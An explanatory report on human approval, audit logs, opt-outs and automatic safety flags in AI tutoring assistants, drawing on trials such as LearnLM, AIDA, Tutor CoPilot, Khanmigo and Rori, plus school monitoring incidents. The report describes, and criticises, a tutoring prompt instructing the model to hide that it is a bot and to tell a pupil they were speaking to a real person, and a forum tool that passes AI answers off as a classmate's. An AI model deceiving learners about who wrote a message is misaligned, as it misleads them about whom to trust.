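# Human review, audit logs and opt-outs in AI tutoring and training assistants

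## AI tutoring and training assistants, and three safeguards for them

An AI tutoring or training assistant is software that explains, asks questions, gives feedback or assesses learners in a school, university or workplace course. It is built on a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. Three safeguards commonly accompany it. Human-in-the-loop review means that a person can check and change what the AI does, before or after it takes effect. An audit log is a record detailed enough for a third party to reconstruct what happened. An opt-out is a choice by a learner, family, educator or institution not to use an AI feature, or not to let a company keep or reuse data.

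These safeguards matter more when the software does more of the teaching. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) describes a Stanford research brief that sorts tutoring by the degree of human involvement. The evidence for tutoring done entirely by a human is robust. Research is still emerging on two mixed forms, one in which a human tutor talks to the student while an AI tool assists behind the scenes, and another in which the student talks to the AI while a human oversees and intervenes. Few researchers have studied students working with the AI alone, and in one study 40–47% of the students who worked independently never used the platform.

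### One exchange from end to end

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. The trial put LearnLM, a Google language model adapted for teaching, into the tutoring chat of Eedi, an online mathematics platform. The example below uses an invented pupil but follows the sequence of an exchange in the trial, which is unusually well documented.

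A pupil asked to add 1/2 and 1/3 picks 2/5. Because this is a wrong answer to the first question in a unit, the platform opens a chat. Before the pupil types anything, the platform assembles a system prompt, the standing instructions that it sends to the model with every message and that the learner normally does not see. In the trial, the prompt instructed LearnLM to take a Socratic approach by asking questions until the pupil found the mistake. It also included the full question, the pupil's wrong answer, and explanations of the misconception behind it, for the pupil and for a teacher. It contained nothing about earlier sessions, so the model had no record of having tutored the same pupil before.

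The pupil writes, "I added the tops and then the bottoms." The platform sends this message and the prompt to the model, which returns a draft, perhaps "Is 2/5 bigger or smaller than the 1/2 you started with?" In the trial, a human tutor read the draft and approved it, edited it or wrote something else before the platform sent a reply.

A product without that tutor relies at this point on filters, software that scans the learner's message, the draft or both and blocks what it classes as harmful or unsuitable. *Generative AI*, the Department for Education's product safety standards for such tools in England, says filters should work throughout a conversation, cope with misspellings, images and several languages, and adjust to the learner's age and needs. If the draft passes, the learner sees it, and the cycle starts again with the next message.

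People can intervene, software can write a record and somebody can decline at nearly every step:

| Step | Who can step in | What can go into the record | Who can decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | An administrator or teacher restricts the tool by age, course or task | The settings, and who changed them | The institution leaves the tool off; a parent withholds consent where the law asks for it |
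| Learner's message | An educator, if the message raises an alert | The message, its time and the account | The learner asks a person instead |
| System prompt and course material | The product developer or a teacher corrects them | The version that went to the model | The institution or learner switches off memory of past sessions |
| Model's draft | A tutor approves, edits or replaces it | The draft and every change to it | The tutor ignores it and writes a reply |
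| Filters | A member of staff follows up a blocked message | What the filter blocked | Usually nobody, since safety filters stay on |
| Reply and afterwards | An educator reads the conversation and corrects an error | The reply as sent; later, who opened the record | The institution or family asks for deletion |

The third column includes two different records. The interaction log holds what the learner wrote, what the AI answered and what any reviewer changed, while the access log shows who opened or altered the stored data, and when. An interaction log is less useful if it contains only the learner's messages and the replies as sent, because when a tutor replaces a bad draft, the evidence of what the model got wrong is in that draft. The LearnLM Team could study the model's errors only because the trial had kept the drafts along with the tutors' decisions.

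### The parties

The model developer, which was Google in the trial, trains the language model. The product developer turns the model into a teaching tool by writing the system prompt, choosing the course material and adding filters. The platform provider runs the learning, office or search system that delivers the assistant, and holds its settings. One company often fills several of these roles. Eedi ran both the platform and the tutoring service, and Microsoft builds AI features for schools and also supplies the office software in which pupils find them.

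The institution is the school, district, university or employer that deploys the assistant. The educator teaches with it but may not be the person who reviews it. The 17 tutors who checked LearnLM's drafts worked remotely through Eedi, so they could correct a message about fractions but did not see the pupil every day as a class teacher would. The learner is last in this chain and can usually see the least of it. For younger learners, a parent makes some of the decisions, generally through the school rather than with the company.

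Rules and contracts use other names for these parties. EU law separates the provider of an AI system from its deployer, the body that uses it. The *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is an agreement between Microsoft and the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training body founded by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a US union. It uses the terms "AI Provider" and "EDU Customer". Neither pair of terms distinguishes the maker of the model from the maker of the teaching product. That distinction matters when a pupil receives a wrong answer and someone has to find out why.

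### What can go wrong

The plainest failure is a wrong explanation, such as telling the pupil that 2/5 is correct. This seems to be rare in a well-prepared setting. Supervising tutors in the LearnLM trial edited or rewrote 926 of the assistant's 3,617 drafts, and among those 926 they found five factual errors and no harmful content. The count leaves out any error that a tutor missed and approved. The trial also covered school mathematics with the misconception already in the prompt, which is about as favourable as conditions get.

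An assistant can also fail by giving away a correct answer, as when a pupil types "just tell me" and receives 5/6 with full working. England's Department for Education expects products to begin with hints or partial steps and to show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. But tutors in the trial often overrode LearnLM because it kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience, so a rule that simply withholds answers would not be enough.

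Harmful content gets through when, for instance, a pupil misspells a blocked word and the filter recognises only the correct spelling. A missed sign of distress is harder to spot because there may be nothing wrong with the assistant's reply itself. For example, a pupil might write late at night that "no one will help", and the assistant might simply continue the fractions lesson. The department's list of signs includes that kind of phrase, spikes in night-time use and repeated refusal to end a session. Some of these signs appear only across many messages, so a reviewer who reads drafts one at a time may well miss them.

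An assistant can also grade unfairly. For example, it might mark down an essay by a pupil who is still learning English because of the phrasing, although the task was to judge the argument. On its page about the AI Act's education rules, the European Commission warns that badly designed systems can perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. A grade also has a more lasting effect than a chat message, since it can determine which course or institution the pupil goes to next.

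A company could misuse data by training its next model on a pupil's conversation about a difficult week at home. The agreement between the National Academy for AI Instruction and Microsoft forbids training on student or educator data, with a narrow exception for safety and security, but teachers could not detect a violation by reading the assistant's replies. Protection therefore has to come from records of what the company did with the data, from the contract, or from never giving the company the data.

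### Review before, during and after

It is useful to distinguish human review that happens before the AI's output takes effect on the learner from review that happens after. One form of review before that point is prior approval, in which a person approves, edits or replaces everything the AI drafts before it reaches the learner. The LearnLM trial worked this way. So does a tutor who generates practice exercises with an AI tool and reads them before handing them out, one of the uses that Langreo reports from the Stanford brief.

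During the exchange, the learner talks to the AI directly and a person can interrupt. Since no teacher can follow thirty conversations at once, such review usually relies on flags, which automatically mark a message or conversation for a person to look at. Software can also stop and wait for a human at set points. The Department for Education expects time limits that a learner cannot bypass, after which a teacher or administrator must reset the session. It also expects either some friction or a teacher's approval before a learner can move from a coaching mode to one where full solutions are easier to get.

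Review afterwards means reading logs or summary reports once the learner has seen the reply. It can lead to a corrected mark, a conversation with a pupil or a better system prompt. But a teacher who opens the report on Friday cannot stop a pupil from learning the wrong rule for adding fractions on Tuesday.

Grading fits the timetable less neatly because the teacher reviews the mark after the AI proposes it but before it takes effect, provided that the pupil has not yet seen it. This order gives the teacher a real chance to change the mark. However, seeing the AI's mark first invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

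Rule-makers do not always specify whether a person must review a decision before or after it takes effect. The academy's agreement with Microsoft bars AI systems from making decisions for educators and students "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval". On a plain reading, a decision could take effect before anyone reviewed it, as long as the product allowed a person to review it later.

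### Training at work

Workplace training uses similar software, but the learners are adults with no parent to act for them, and the institution is their employer. A manager may see their results. A course may end in a certificate that an employee needs to operate a machine or keep a job, in which case a wrongly marked answer can cost them wages. An employee who declines the assistant or objects to the log does so in view of the people who decide on promotion. University students have some of the same independence, but depend on the institution for a degree instead of a salary.

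There is little published evidence on how the three safeguards perform in company training, and claims about employees rest mostly on analogy with schools. Rules for company training are also limited. England's standards are for products in schools and colleges. The academy's agreement covers educational entities in the United States and excludes general-purpose workplace assistants, even when a school uses one. EU law is broader, since it covers vocational training and also treats some employment uses as high-risk, but not every AI system in those sectors is high-risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

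### Three rule texts and their legal force

England's Department for Education issued *Generative AI* (2025) on 22 January 2025. An update on 19 January 2026 added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The document is guidance, not law, and is mainly for developers and suppliers. Following it can help them and their customers comply with laws on data protection, equality and online safety.

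Annex III of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, classes four uses of AI in education and vocational training as high-risk: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The duties for these uses were to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027.

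The AI Safety and Privacy Standard is a two-year contract that AFT president Randi Weingarten signed for the academy and Brad Smith signed for Microsoft on 7 September 2026. A US school district can enforce the contract's protections only once they are part of its own agreement with Microsoft. According to the news site K-12 Dive, districts can add them from 1 November without renegotiating.

Each of the three safeguards has less immediate force than its title suggests. An assistant that only explains and asks questions is not clearly on the EU's list of high-risk systems. One that evaluates learning outcomes to steer what the pupil does next probably is, because Annex III expressly mentions steering. The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate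 deadline of 2 August 2030.

The American agreement is newer and narrower. Education Week (2026) reported that Microsoft was the only company to have signed by September 2026, while the union was still negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft can leave on 60 days' written notice, but the ban on training with data it has already collected still applies after the agreement ends. Mother Jones' *A teachers union and Microsoft just made an AI safety deal* (2026) questioned how anyone would enforce the terms, since the agreement sets no deadline for fixing a breach.

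## Human approval before a message reaches the learner

Prior approval is the strictest form of review, because a bad draft reaches the learner only if a person lets it through. It also requires a person to check every message. Whether that is worth the effort depends on what reviewers change and whether learners do better as a result, and *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* has data on both.

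### How tutors approved LearnLM's drafts

The LearnLM trial randomly assigned 91 of its 165 pupils to written hints and the other 74 to live tutoring. When one of the 74 got the first question of a unit wrong, a team of tutors on call during lessons received an alert, and one of them opened a chat. The platform then randomly assigned that tutor either to write every message alone or to supervise LearnLM, so the same tutors did both, often on the same day.

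In a supervised session, the prompt gave LearnLM the question, the misconception behind the wrong answer, and the pupil's first name, year group and predicted quiz score. It also included an instruction suited to these details, such as to use brief, simple language for a pupil with a predicted score below 50%. The rest of the prompt contained style rules (one question at a time, British English, never give the answer) and a list of example replies to imitate.

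The tutor then approved, edited or replaced LearnLM's draft. Tutors were told to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it as their own message. A typical session lasted about eight turns.

When asking for consent, the researchers told pupils that tutors might rely on AI support, but the chat screen looked the same whether or not the AI was drafting. LearnLM's prompt included an instruction not to reveal that it was a bot, and one of the model replies to a rude pupil was a reminder that they were speaking to a real person. This was true in that a real person had approved the sentence, but a pupil would probably have taken it to mean that a person had written it.

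### What the tutors changed

Tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts unedited, or 74.4%. The share rises to 76.4% when counting drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. The median edit altered 59 characters.

The research team also sorted the edits by their apparent purpose. Google's Gemini model classified them first, and then researchers and two expert tutors checked the classifications.

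| Main reason for the edit | Share of edits | Example from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | The pupil had the right answer and the draft asked for an explanation of it. The tutor supplied the explanation instead. |
| Clarity or accuracy | 33.6% | The draft asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context". The tutor asked how many students were in the class. |
| Tone | 19.5% | The tutor changed "Okay" to "Great". |

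Tutors made pacing edits even though the prompt already allowed what they wanted. When a pupil knew the correct answer, the model could offer to return them to the lesson or dig deeper in case they were guessing. LearnLM seems to have dug deeper more often than the tutors liked. A better prompt might shift that balance, but someone would still have to judge whether a particular pupil had had enough.

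The approval rate should be read with care because it measures what tutors were willing to send, and a tutor with several chats open has a reason to approve a draft that is only adequate. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. One of the five factual errors in the drafts was a wrong digit in a question about highest common factors. The tutor fixed it by changing one character, so that draft counts towards the 76.4% that needed little or no editing.

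### What the pupils learned

The researchers checked whether pupils could correct their mistake, got anything right in the rest of the unit, and could answer the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic. The ranges in the table are 95% credible intervals, meaning that each has a 95% probability of containing the true figure, given the data and the statistical model.

| Correct answers after help | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor approving |
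|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) |
| At least one later answer in the unit | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |

Both kinds of tutoring were clearly better than hints at correcting the immediate mistake, and the two performed similarly. On the next topic, the supervised sessions did better by 5.5 percentage points, a larger gap, but the interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4. The LearnLM Team estimates a 93.6% probability that supervised sessions were really better.

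That result is promising, but it does not show an advantage. The interval includes the possibility of no difference, the comparison uses 328 supervised sessions and 376 human ones, and the companies that built the model and the platform ran the trial. It seems safer to conclude that giving tutors LearnLM's drafts did no visible harm to learning over a few weeks, and may have helped.

Two features of the design could have distorted the comparisons. Some tutors said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM. If they used these when tutoring alone, the measured gap between the two kinds of session would be too small. Pupils who cancelled a tutoring session received a hint and were counted in the hint group, so if impatient pupils cancelled more often, hints would seem less effective than they are.

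### Why the trial does not test the AI alone

In the trial, pupils received a LearnLM draft only after a tutor had approved it. The learning results therefore reflect the model working with a qualified teacher who could overrule it. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* says the results suggest that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". I think that reading is mistaken for two reasons, though the high approval rate makes it appealing.

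Tutors changed about a quarter of the drafts. If every draft had the same independent chance of being approved unchanged, only about one in eleven eight-turn sessions would have had no edits. Edits probably clustered in difficult sessions, so the real share is likely to be higher, but many pupils would still have had a different conversation without the tutor.

The approval rate also depends on the supervision. With each request, LearnLM received the conversation so far, presumably as the pupil had seen it. After a tutor had helped a frustrated pupil return to the problem, LearnLM had a better conversation to build on in its next draft. Without the tutor, one badly judged question could have led to several more.

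The LearnLM Team chose full supervision to protect the pupils, which is reasonable for a first trial, but the trial did not measure how much the approval step contributes. To measure that, researchers would need some sessions in which drafts went straight to the pupil while a person watched and could stop the chat.

### AIDA: approving answers on a course forum

Reviewing a message before sending it keeps the pupil waiting in a live chat, but students on a course forum already expect to wait, so a reviewer has more time. In *Oversight in Action*, Qiao, Denny and Giacaman (2025) describe AIDA, a forum assistant they built for this setting and used in a second-year programming course at the University of Auckland.

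AIDA drafts a reply only when the instructor asks for one. The instructor types a command in a comment under a student's question, and the software hides the comment from students. The command #help searches the course materials and the previous year's forum posts and lists up to five likely matches from each. The command #reply produces a private draft, and the instructor can attach any of these matches to it and add instructions such as "explain this for a beginner". The instructor then edits the draft and publishes it, or deletes it and tries again.

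Over six weeks, the instructor used AIDA to answer 95 of the 253 posts students left on the forum. More than half of the published answers needed fewer than ten edits, and most edits removed material. In one case, a student asked about a detail of an assignment, and the instructor cut a code example from the draft.

These figures are not directly comparable with LearnLM's. Qiao and colleagues counted edits only in answers that the instructor adopted, whereas the LearnLM Team counted every draft. The instructor often deleted a first draft and asked for another with more specific guidance, so the edit count leaves out those rejected drafts. The evidence on workload comes from an interview with this one instructor, who found AIDA helpful overall but sometimes found it quicker to write a short answer without it. The study did not measure learning.

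The interview also showed a weakness in prior approval. When the instructor did not know the answer to a question, they sometimes used AIDA's explanation instead of searching online. A reviewer who does not know the answer can still judge whether a draft is clear and polite, but is less likely to notice that it is wrong.

AIDA also had a command, #anon, that made an AI-drafted answer appear to come from an anonymous fellow student. It was meant to encourage students to help one another, and about three quarters of the instructor's drafting commands included it. Students knew that the forum had an AI module but not which posts came from it, and some replied to the supposed classmate with follow-up questions. A student who thinks a classmate wrote an answer cannot know that an instructor has checked it, and may trust it less than they should.

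### Tutor CoPilot: advising the tutor

Tutor CoPilot suggests replies to a human tutor and never addresses the pupil. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested it with FEV Tutor, a company that taught mathematics by online chat. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can click a button to ask for help. The software removes names from the conversation and sends at most the ten most recent messages to an outside language model, according to J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*. It then shows the tutor three possible replies. The tutor can edit one, ask for new ones, choose a different teaching strategy or ignore them all.

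If a LearnLM supervisor stops paying attention and keeps clicking "approve", the learner receives the AI's words, whereas a tutor who never opens Tutor CoPilot still sends their own.

The trial ran from March to May 2024 in nine schools in a southern US district. The revised paper covers 783 tutors, 388 of whom had access to the tool, and 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6. Pupils changed tutors from session to session, so the researchers compared sessions. Their main measure was the exit ticket, a short test pupils must pass before starting the next lesson.

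Pupils passed in 66% of sessions when their tutor had access to Tutor CoPilot, compared with 62% without access. This 4-point gain has a standard error of 1.5 points, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. For the tutors rated lowest before the trial, the pass rate was 65% with access and 56% without, a gain of 9 points.

Tutors did not use the tool much. Wang and colleagues recorded just over 2,000 clicks across 2,014 sessions, and several clicks could come from the same session. They estimate that using the tool raised the pass rate by 14 points, compared with 4 points for having access to it, which suggests that tutors opened it in fewer than a third of sessions. The 14-point estimate assumes that access made no difference unless the tutor used the tool. That may not be quite true, because tutors with access also had extra training, although the researchers expect that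 the training had only a small effect.

An analysis of the chat messages found that tutors with access to the tool were about 10% more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking and less likely to offer generic praise, which gives some idea of how the tool helped. However, requests to explain made up only about 3% of tutors' messages, so the increase was small in absolute terms and may not account for the whole gain.

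Wang and colleagues found no significant improvement in end-of-year test scores. This is only weak evidence against a lasting benefit, because the trial was short and most pupils had little contact with tutors who had the tool. For now, the evidence supports a short-term improvement in pupils' mastery, especially when the tutor has more to learn.

The supervisors in the LearnLM trial were all qualified teachers, and 10 of the 17 had taught for more than ten years. Nobody has shown that less experienced reviewers would know when to overrule an AI draft. Tutor CoPilot's results suggest that AI advice can improve less experienced tutors' own teaching, but judging a finished draft is a different skill.

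### When a person supervises but does not approve

Langreo reports that *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a Stanford brief from the National Student Support Accelerator, concluded that adding human oversight to AI tutors helps engagement but not achievement, and that the strongest results so far come from tools built for human tutors. At first glance, these findings seem to count against human review.

 

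The finding appears to come from *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026), a study of an AI reading tutor in two school districts. According to the Overdeck Family Foundation, 355 pupils in grades 1 to 5 used the tutor either independently or with support from a person, who encouraged them to take part and helped with technical problems. This support was quite different from approving messages before they reached the pupils.

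The pupils also used the software very little. K-12 Dive reports averages of 2.18 minutes a week in one district and 5.23 in the other, even though schools had set time aside. Human support added one minute a week in the first district and 4.4 in the second. A few extra minutes a week were unlikely to visibly improve reading, so the lack of an effect on achievement is weak evidence of what a reviewer could do for a pupil who was using the tutor properly.

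The two-year trial of Khanmigo points to the same difficulty on a larger scale. Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the non-profit online learning platform Khan Academy, gives hints and questions instead of answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly assigned whole grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools to practise on Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial mathematics sessions, while other grades continued with their usual mix of teaching and software. A teacher or specialist led each group of roughly four to eight pupils, but nobody approved Khanmigo's messages before pupils saw them.

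Mathematics scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread) over a school year. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) cite an average of 0.32 for human tutoring and about 0.10 for Khan Academy practice without generative AI at a similar level of use, so the practice may explain the whole gain. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the platform's founder, prefers a figure of 0.14, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. That figure still does not separate the effect of the tutor from that of the practice.

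Almost all pupils (96%) tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most of the rest were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A reviewer who approved every reply would therefore have had little to improve.

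In the LearnLM trial, by contrast, the platform opened a chat as soon as a pupil made a mistake, which may matter as much as the human approval. Asher and colleagues tested an AI tutor that started a conversation after each answer, with no person checking its messages. They recruited 400 adults online to practise one type of algebra problem. On questions like the ones they had practised, those with the AI tutor scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those who read explanations of the answer.

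An unsupervised tutor can help people learn when it steps in at the right time, at least when the learners are adults, the task is narrow and the test comes straight afterwards. This does not show that it would be safe to leave a 13-year-old alone with one. Human approval can stop a bad message, but it does not make a pupil start a conversation, so schools that want to screen messages and get pupils to use the tutor may need to arrange the two separately.

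### Approving actions as well as messages

A tutor who approves a poor message can correct it fairly easily in the next one, but an assistant's actions can be harder to undo. If a pupil asks an assistant to finish a worksheet and it submits the work to the teacher, or emails someone outside the school, apologising later does not undo the submission or the email.

The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with AI providers has separate rules for what it calls agentic features, which act on a user's behalf by, for example, sending messages, submitting work, changing settings or making purchases. Schools must be able to switch all such features off for students. Features with consequences outside the provider's own systems must stay off until an authorised administrator turns them on.

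Turning these features on requires the customer's explicit approval, scoped permissions (limits on what each feature may do), appropriate human oversight and complete audit logging. If a school lets an assistant submit homework, for example, scoped permissions might allow it to upload a file to one course but not to message the teacher or change an earlier submission. The log would have to record what the assistant uploaded and when.

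Safety functions that detect dangers such as bullying or self-harm are an exception. They can stay on by default, provided that they take no action with external consequences without human review or controls that the customer has approved. For example, a system could detect a worrying message but could not contact an outside service on its own unless the school had agreed to this.

This approval is weaker than that of the LearnLM tutors, who approved each message. The administrator approves a feature, perhaps once for a whole district. After that, the agreement calls for "appropriate human oversight" but does not specify whether a person must confirm each submission or email. A school that wants such a check would have to add it to its own settings or contract.

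The default also depends on whether a message leaves the provider's systems. Microsoft, which has signed the agreement, supplies email and document software to many schools, so a message from one pupil to another might never leave Microsoft's systems. On a plain reading, the off-by-default rule might not cover that message, although the school could still disable the feature.

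## Automatic flags that call in a human

A tutor can approve every message for a handful of pupils during a lesson, but nobody can do that for thousands of pupils using an assistant at home in the evening. Products on that scale tend to rely on flags raised by a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It usually scores each message for how likely it is to contain content such as self-harm, threats or harassment.

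After a score triggers an alert, someone must judge how urgent it is, a step called triage, and then act on it.

| Step | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier scores the message | Examples of how these learners really write, in every language they use | It misreads slang, jokes and misspellings, or scores one message without the ones before it |
| The software compares the score with a threshold | Someone who sets the cut-off and rechecks it whenever the classifier changes | A low cut-off produces a flood of false alarms, and a high one lets serious messages through |
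| The software blocks the message, redirects the learner or sends an alert | A suitable reply, written in advance, for each level of risk | A distressed pupil gets a telling-off, or silence |
| A named person triages the alert | Working contact details, enough of the conversation to judge it, and cover for absences | The alert goes to a shared inbox, or arrives on a Saturday in August |
| Someone acts | Time, knowledge of the pupil, and authority to call a parent, a counsellor or the police | Nobody is free, or the response is out of proportion |

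Suppose a pupil types "this homework makes me want to kms", where "kms" is slang for "kill myself". A list of banned phrases that has only the full wording will miss it. If the school adds the abbreviation, the list will flag every pupil who complains this way, and most of them will be joking. A classifier built on a language model can consider the rest of the sentence, but here the rest does not show whether the pupil is serious. A teacher who knows the pupil might be able to tell.

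Earlier school monitoring software handled such cases badly. *Will AI be monitoring kids in their classrooms?* (2023), a Boston Globe opinion piece, says that one system, Gaggle, routinely flagged students for using the word "gay", and that keyword searches could not tell a sarcastic "kill yourself" from a real threat.

### The Rori maths tutor

Rori is a chatbot that teaches mathematics over WhatsApp, mainly to low-income middle-school students in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (Levonian and Henkel, 2024) describes adding a short conversation about growth mindset, the belief that ability improves with practice. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now a very old model, wrote Rori's messages in that conversation.

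Every message from the student or the model went through two filters. The first was a list of unambiguous curse words, which the designers included because parents and teachers find a list easier to understand than a statistical model. The second was OpenAI's moderation service, which scores a message from 0 to 1 in each of 11 categories. To set the thresholds, 17 educators and system designers tried to provoke bad exchanges. In 57 conversations, they objected to 39 messages that the filters should have flagged, and the team adjusted the thresholds to match.

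When a student message exceeded a threshold and the risk was low, as with an insult, the software removed the message from the text sent to the model and asked the student to write something more appropriate. If the category was self-harm, threats or sexual content involving minors, the software ended the conversation, told the student that "a real person needs to look at this" and emailed an internal team. Rori would not reply again until someone had reviewed the case.

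The field study ran from 13 February to 1 May 2024 and covered 8,168 students using Rori outside school. The researchers judged none of GPT-3.5's messages objectionable, and their highest moderation score was 0.044. The students wrote 54,384 messages, of which 0.31% scored at least 0.1 in some category. Fewer than 8 in 10,000 triggered a flag, mostly for harassment or sexual content. The only message rated high risk was flagged for self-harm, but the student had used violent language that deserved a correction and showed no sign of self-harm.

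Levonian and Henkel also looked at 48 conversations in which a message scored at least 0.1 but stayed below the thresholds for a flag. In 40 of these, the student had written something that called for caution or correction. GPT-3.5 responded suitably in 37 of the 40, and although its own language was clean, it ignored or sidestepped the problem in the other three.

These results are reassuring about what GPT-3.5 wrote in a scripted chat of at most ten turns, but much less informative about emergencies. The team knew of no serious disclosure by a student, and the one high-risk flag it triaged was the false alarm. Its check of messages scoring just below the thresholds would also have missed a serious message that scored near zero. In an earlier classroom test, the researchers read 100 random conversations and found no harmful message that the filter had missed, but that sample is too small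 to reveal something that happens once in thousands of messages. They also don't report results by language, and the classifier may perform poorly when a student switches from English to, say, Krio.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Serious messages are rare, so false alarms are hard to avoid even with a good classifier. On a hypothetical platform, learners write 100,000 messages a week, 10 of them serious. The table compares two settings, assuming a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag.

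| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious messages caught | 90% | 70% |
| Share of other messages wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Serious messages flagged | 9 | 7 |
| False alarms | about 500 | about 50 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1.8% | 12% |
| Reviewing time per week | about 42 hours | just under 5 hours |
| Serious messages missed | 1 | 3 |

The looser setting is right about 99.5% of ordinary messages, and yet fewer than one in fifty of its flags is real. If *p* is the share of messages that are serious, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of ordinary messages that it wrongly flags, then:

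share of flags that are real = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is 1 in 10,000, false alarms make up most of the denominator. Catching all ten serious messages instead of nine would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Halving the rate of false alarms would nearly double it, to 3.5%.

The choice between the two settings is harder. Each week, the looser one finds two additional serious messages but requires about 38 more hours of reading, or 19 hours for each. If one of those messages came from a suicidal child, most people would probably think the time well spent. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which compared AI judges with a psychologist on the psychological safety of chatbots, supports the looser approach. Its AI judges flagged messages the psychologist would have let pass more often than they missed ones the psychologist would have caught. The paper argues that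 this is the right way to err, since a false alarm only requires a person to take a second look.

That argument assumes that the reviewer reads each flagged message carefully. With the looser setting, a reviewer would read about 55 false alarms for every real one, and might well start skimming. A school with five hours a week for this work would leave most of those flags unread, and could easily find fewer serious messages than it would with the stricter setting.

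The cut-off for automatic flags can be based on how much reviewers have time to read. *Using Language Models to Detect Alarming Student Responses* (Ormerod, Patel and Wang, 2023) describes a system that Cambium Assessment uses on its online testing platform. The company decides what percentage of responses its trained reviewers can read, then sets the cut-off so that the software sends them that percentage, starting with the highest scores. Reviewers pass the real cases to the appropriate authorities. The researchers tested several models on 1,000 responses that experts had confirmed as alarming, including threats, descriptions of abuse and suicidal statements.

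| Share of all responses sent to reviewers | Alarming responses caught by an older word-frequency model | Alarming responses caught by a small language model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 61.3% | 96.3% |
| 0.1% | 69.8% | 97.6% |
| 1% | 88.0% | 99.6% |
| 4% | 94.1% | 99.9% |

Ormerod and colleagues estimate that about 0.012% of responses, or 12 in 100,000, are truly alarming, which is close to the rate in the invented example. At that rate, reviewers who were sent 0.05% of responses would read 50 per 100,000, and 11 or 12 of those, nearly a quarter, would be real cases. Raising the share to 1% would add 950 responses and catch, on average, 0.4 more real cases, or about one for every 2,400 extra responses read.

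The language model does far better than either setting in the example, so a platform with a good classifier may not face such a hard choice. I would still treat 96.3% as optimistic. If the 1,000 test cases came mostly from responses that earlier software or human markers had already noticed, the test left out the indirect ones that everybody missed. Cambium's staff also tested their own system, and they used exam answers and comments rather than tutoring chats. Under heavy load, the software took one to four hours to classify all responses, before any person had started reading.

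At Cambium's estimated rate, six or seven of the 54,384 student messages in the Rori study would have been alarming, but the Rori team found none. Students may have had little reason to disclose anything in a short chat about practising mathematics, or the filter may have missed some alarming messages. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What happened with school account monitoring

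There are few public figures on false alarms in AI tutoring. The closest large set of field data comes from Gaggle, which scans pupils' searches, emails, documents and chats with classmates on school devices and accounts. Gaggle was not designed to supervise a tutor, so its figures are a rough guide at best.

Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports on data that the Associated Press obtained from the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request. The Gaggle software had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, and over 200 of the false alarms came from homework. In one case, staff called students from a photography class to the principal's office over suspected nudity, but the students' own copies of the pictures showed that the software was wrong. The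 district later changed its settings to reduce false alerts.

One real alert in three is much better than one in fifty, but the two figures measure different things. According to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), Gaggle's algorithm first sends a screenshot to the company's own reviewers, who alert the school only if they think the problem might be serious. The Lawrence figure therefore covers only the alerts left after reviewers had removed some of the false alarms. The district may also have counted as real some incidents, such as bullying, that were less serious than the ten messages in the example.

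A false alarm can lead to a pupil's arrest. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had been teasing her about her tan made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat linked to her school email. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

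The software was not obviously wrong to flag the sentence, which mentioned killing people on a particular day. The worst harm came afterward, when a person should have read the joke in context. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left staff little room to do so. A better classifier might have prevented the arrest, as might a rule that let someone talk to the girl first.

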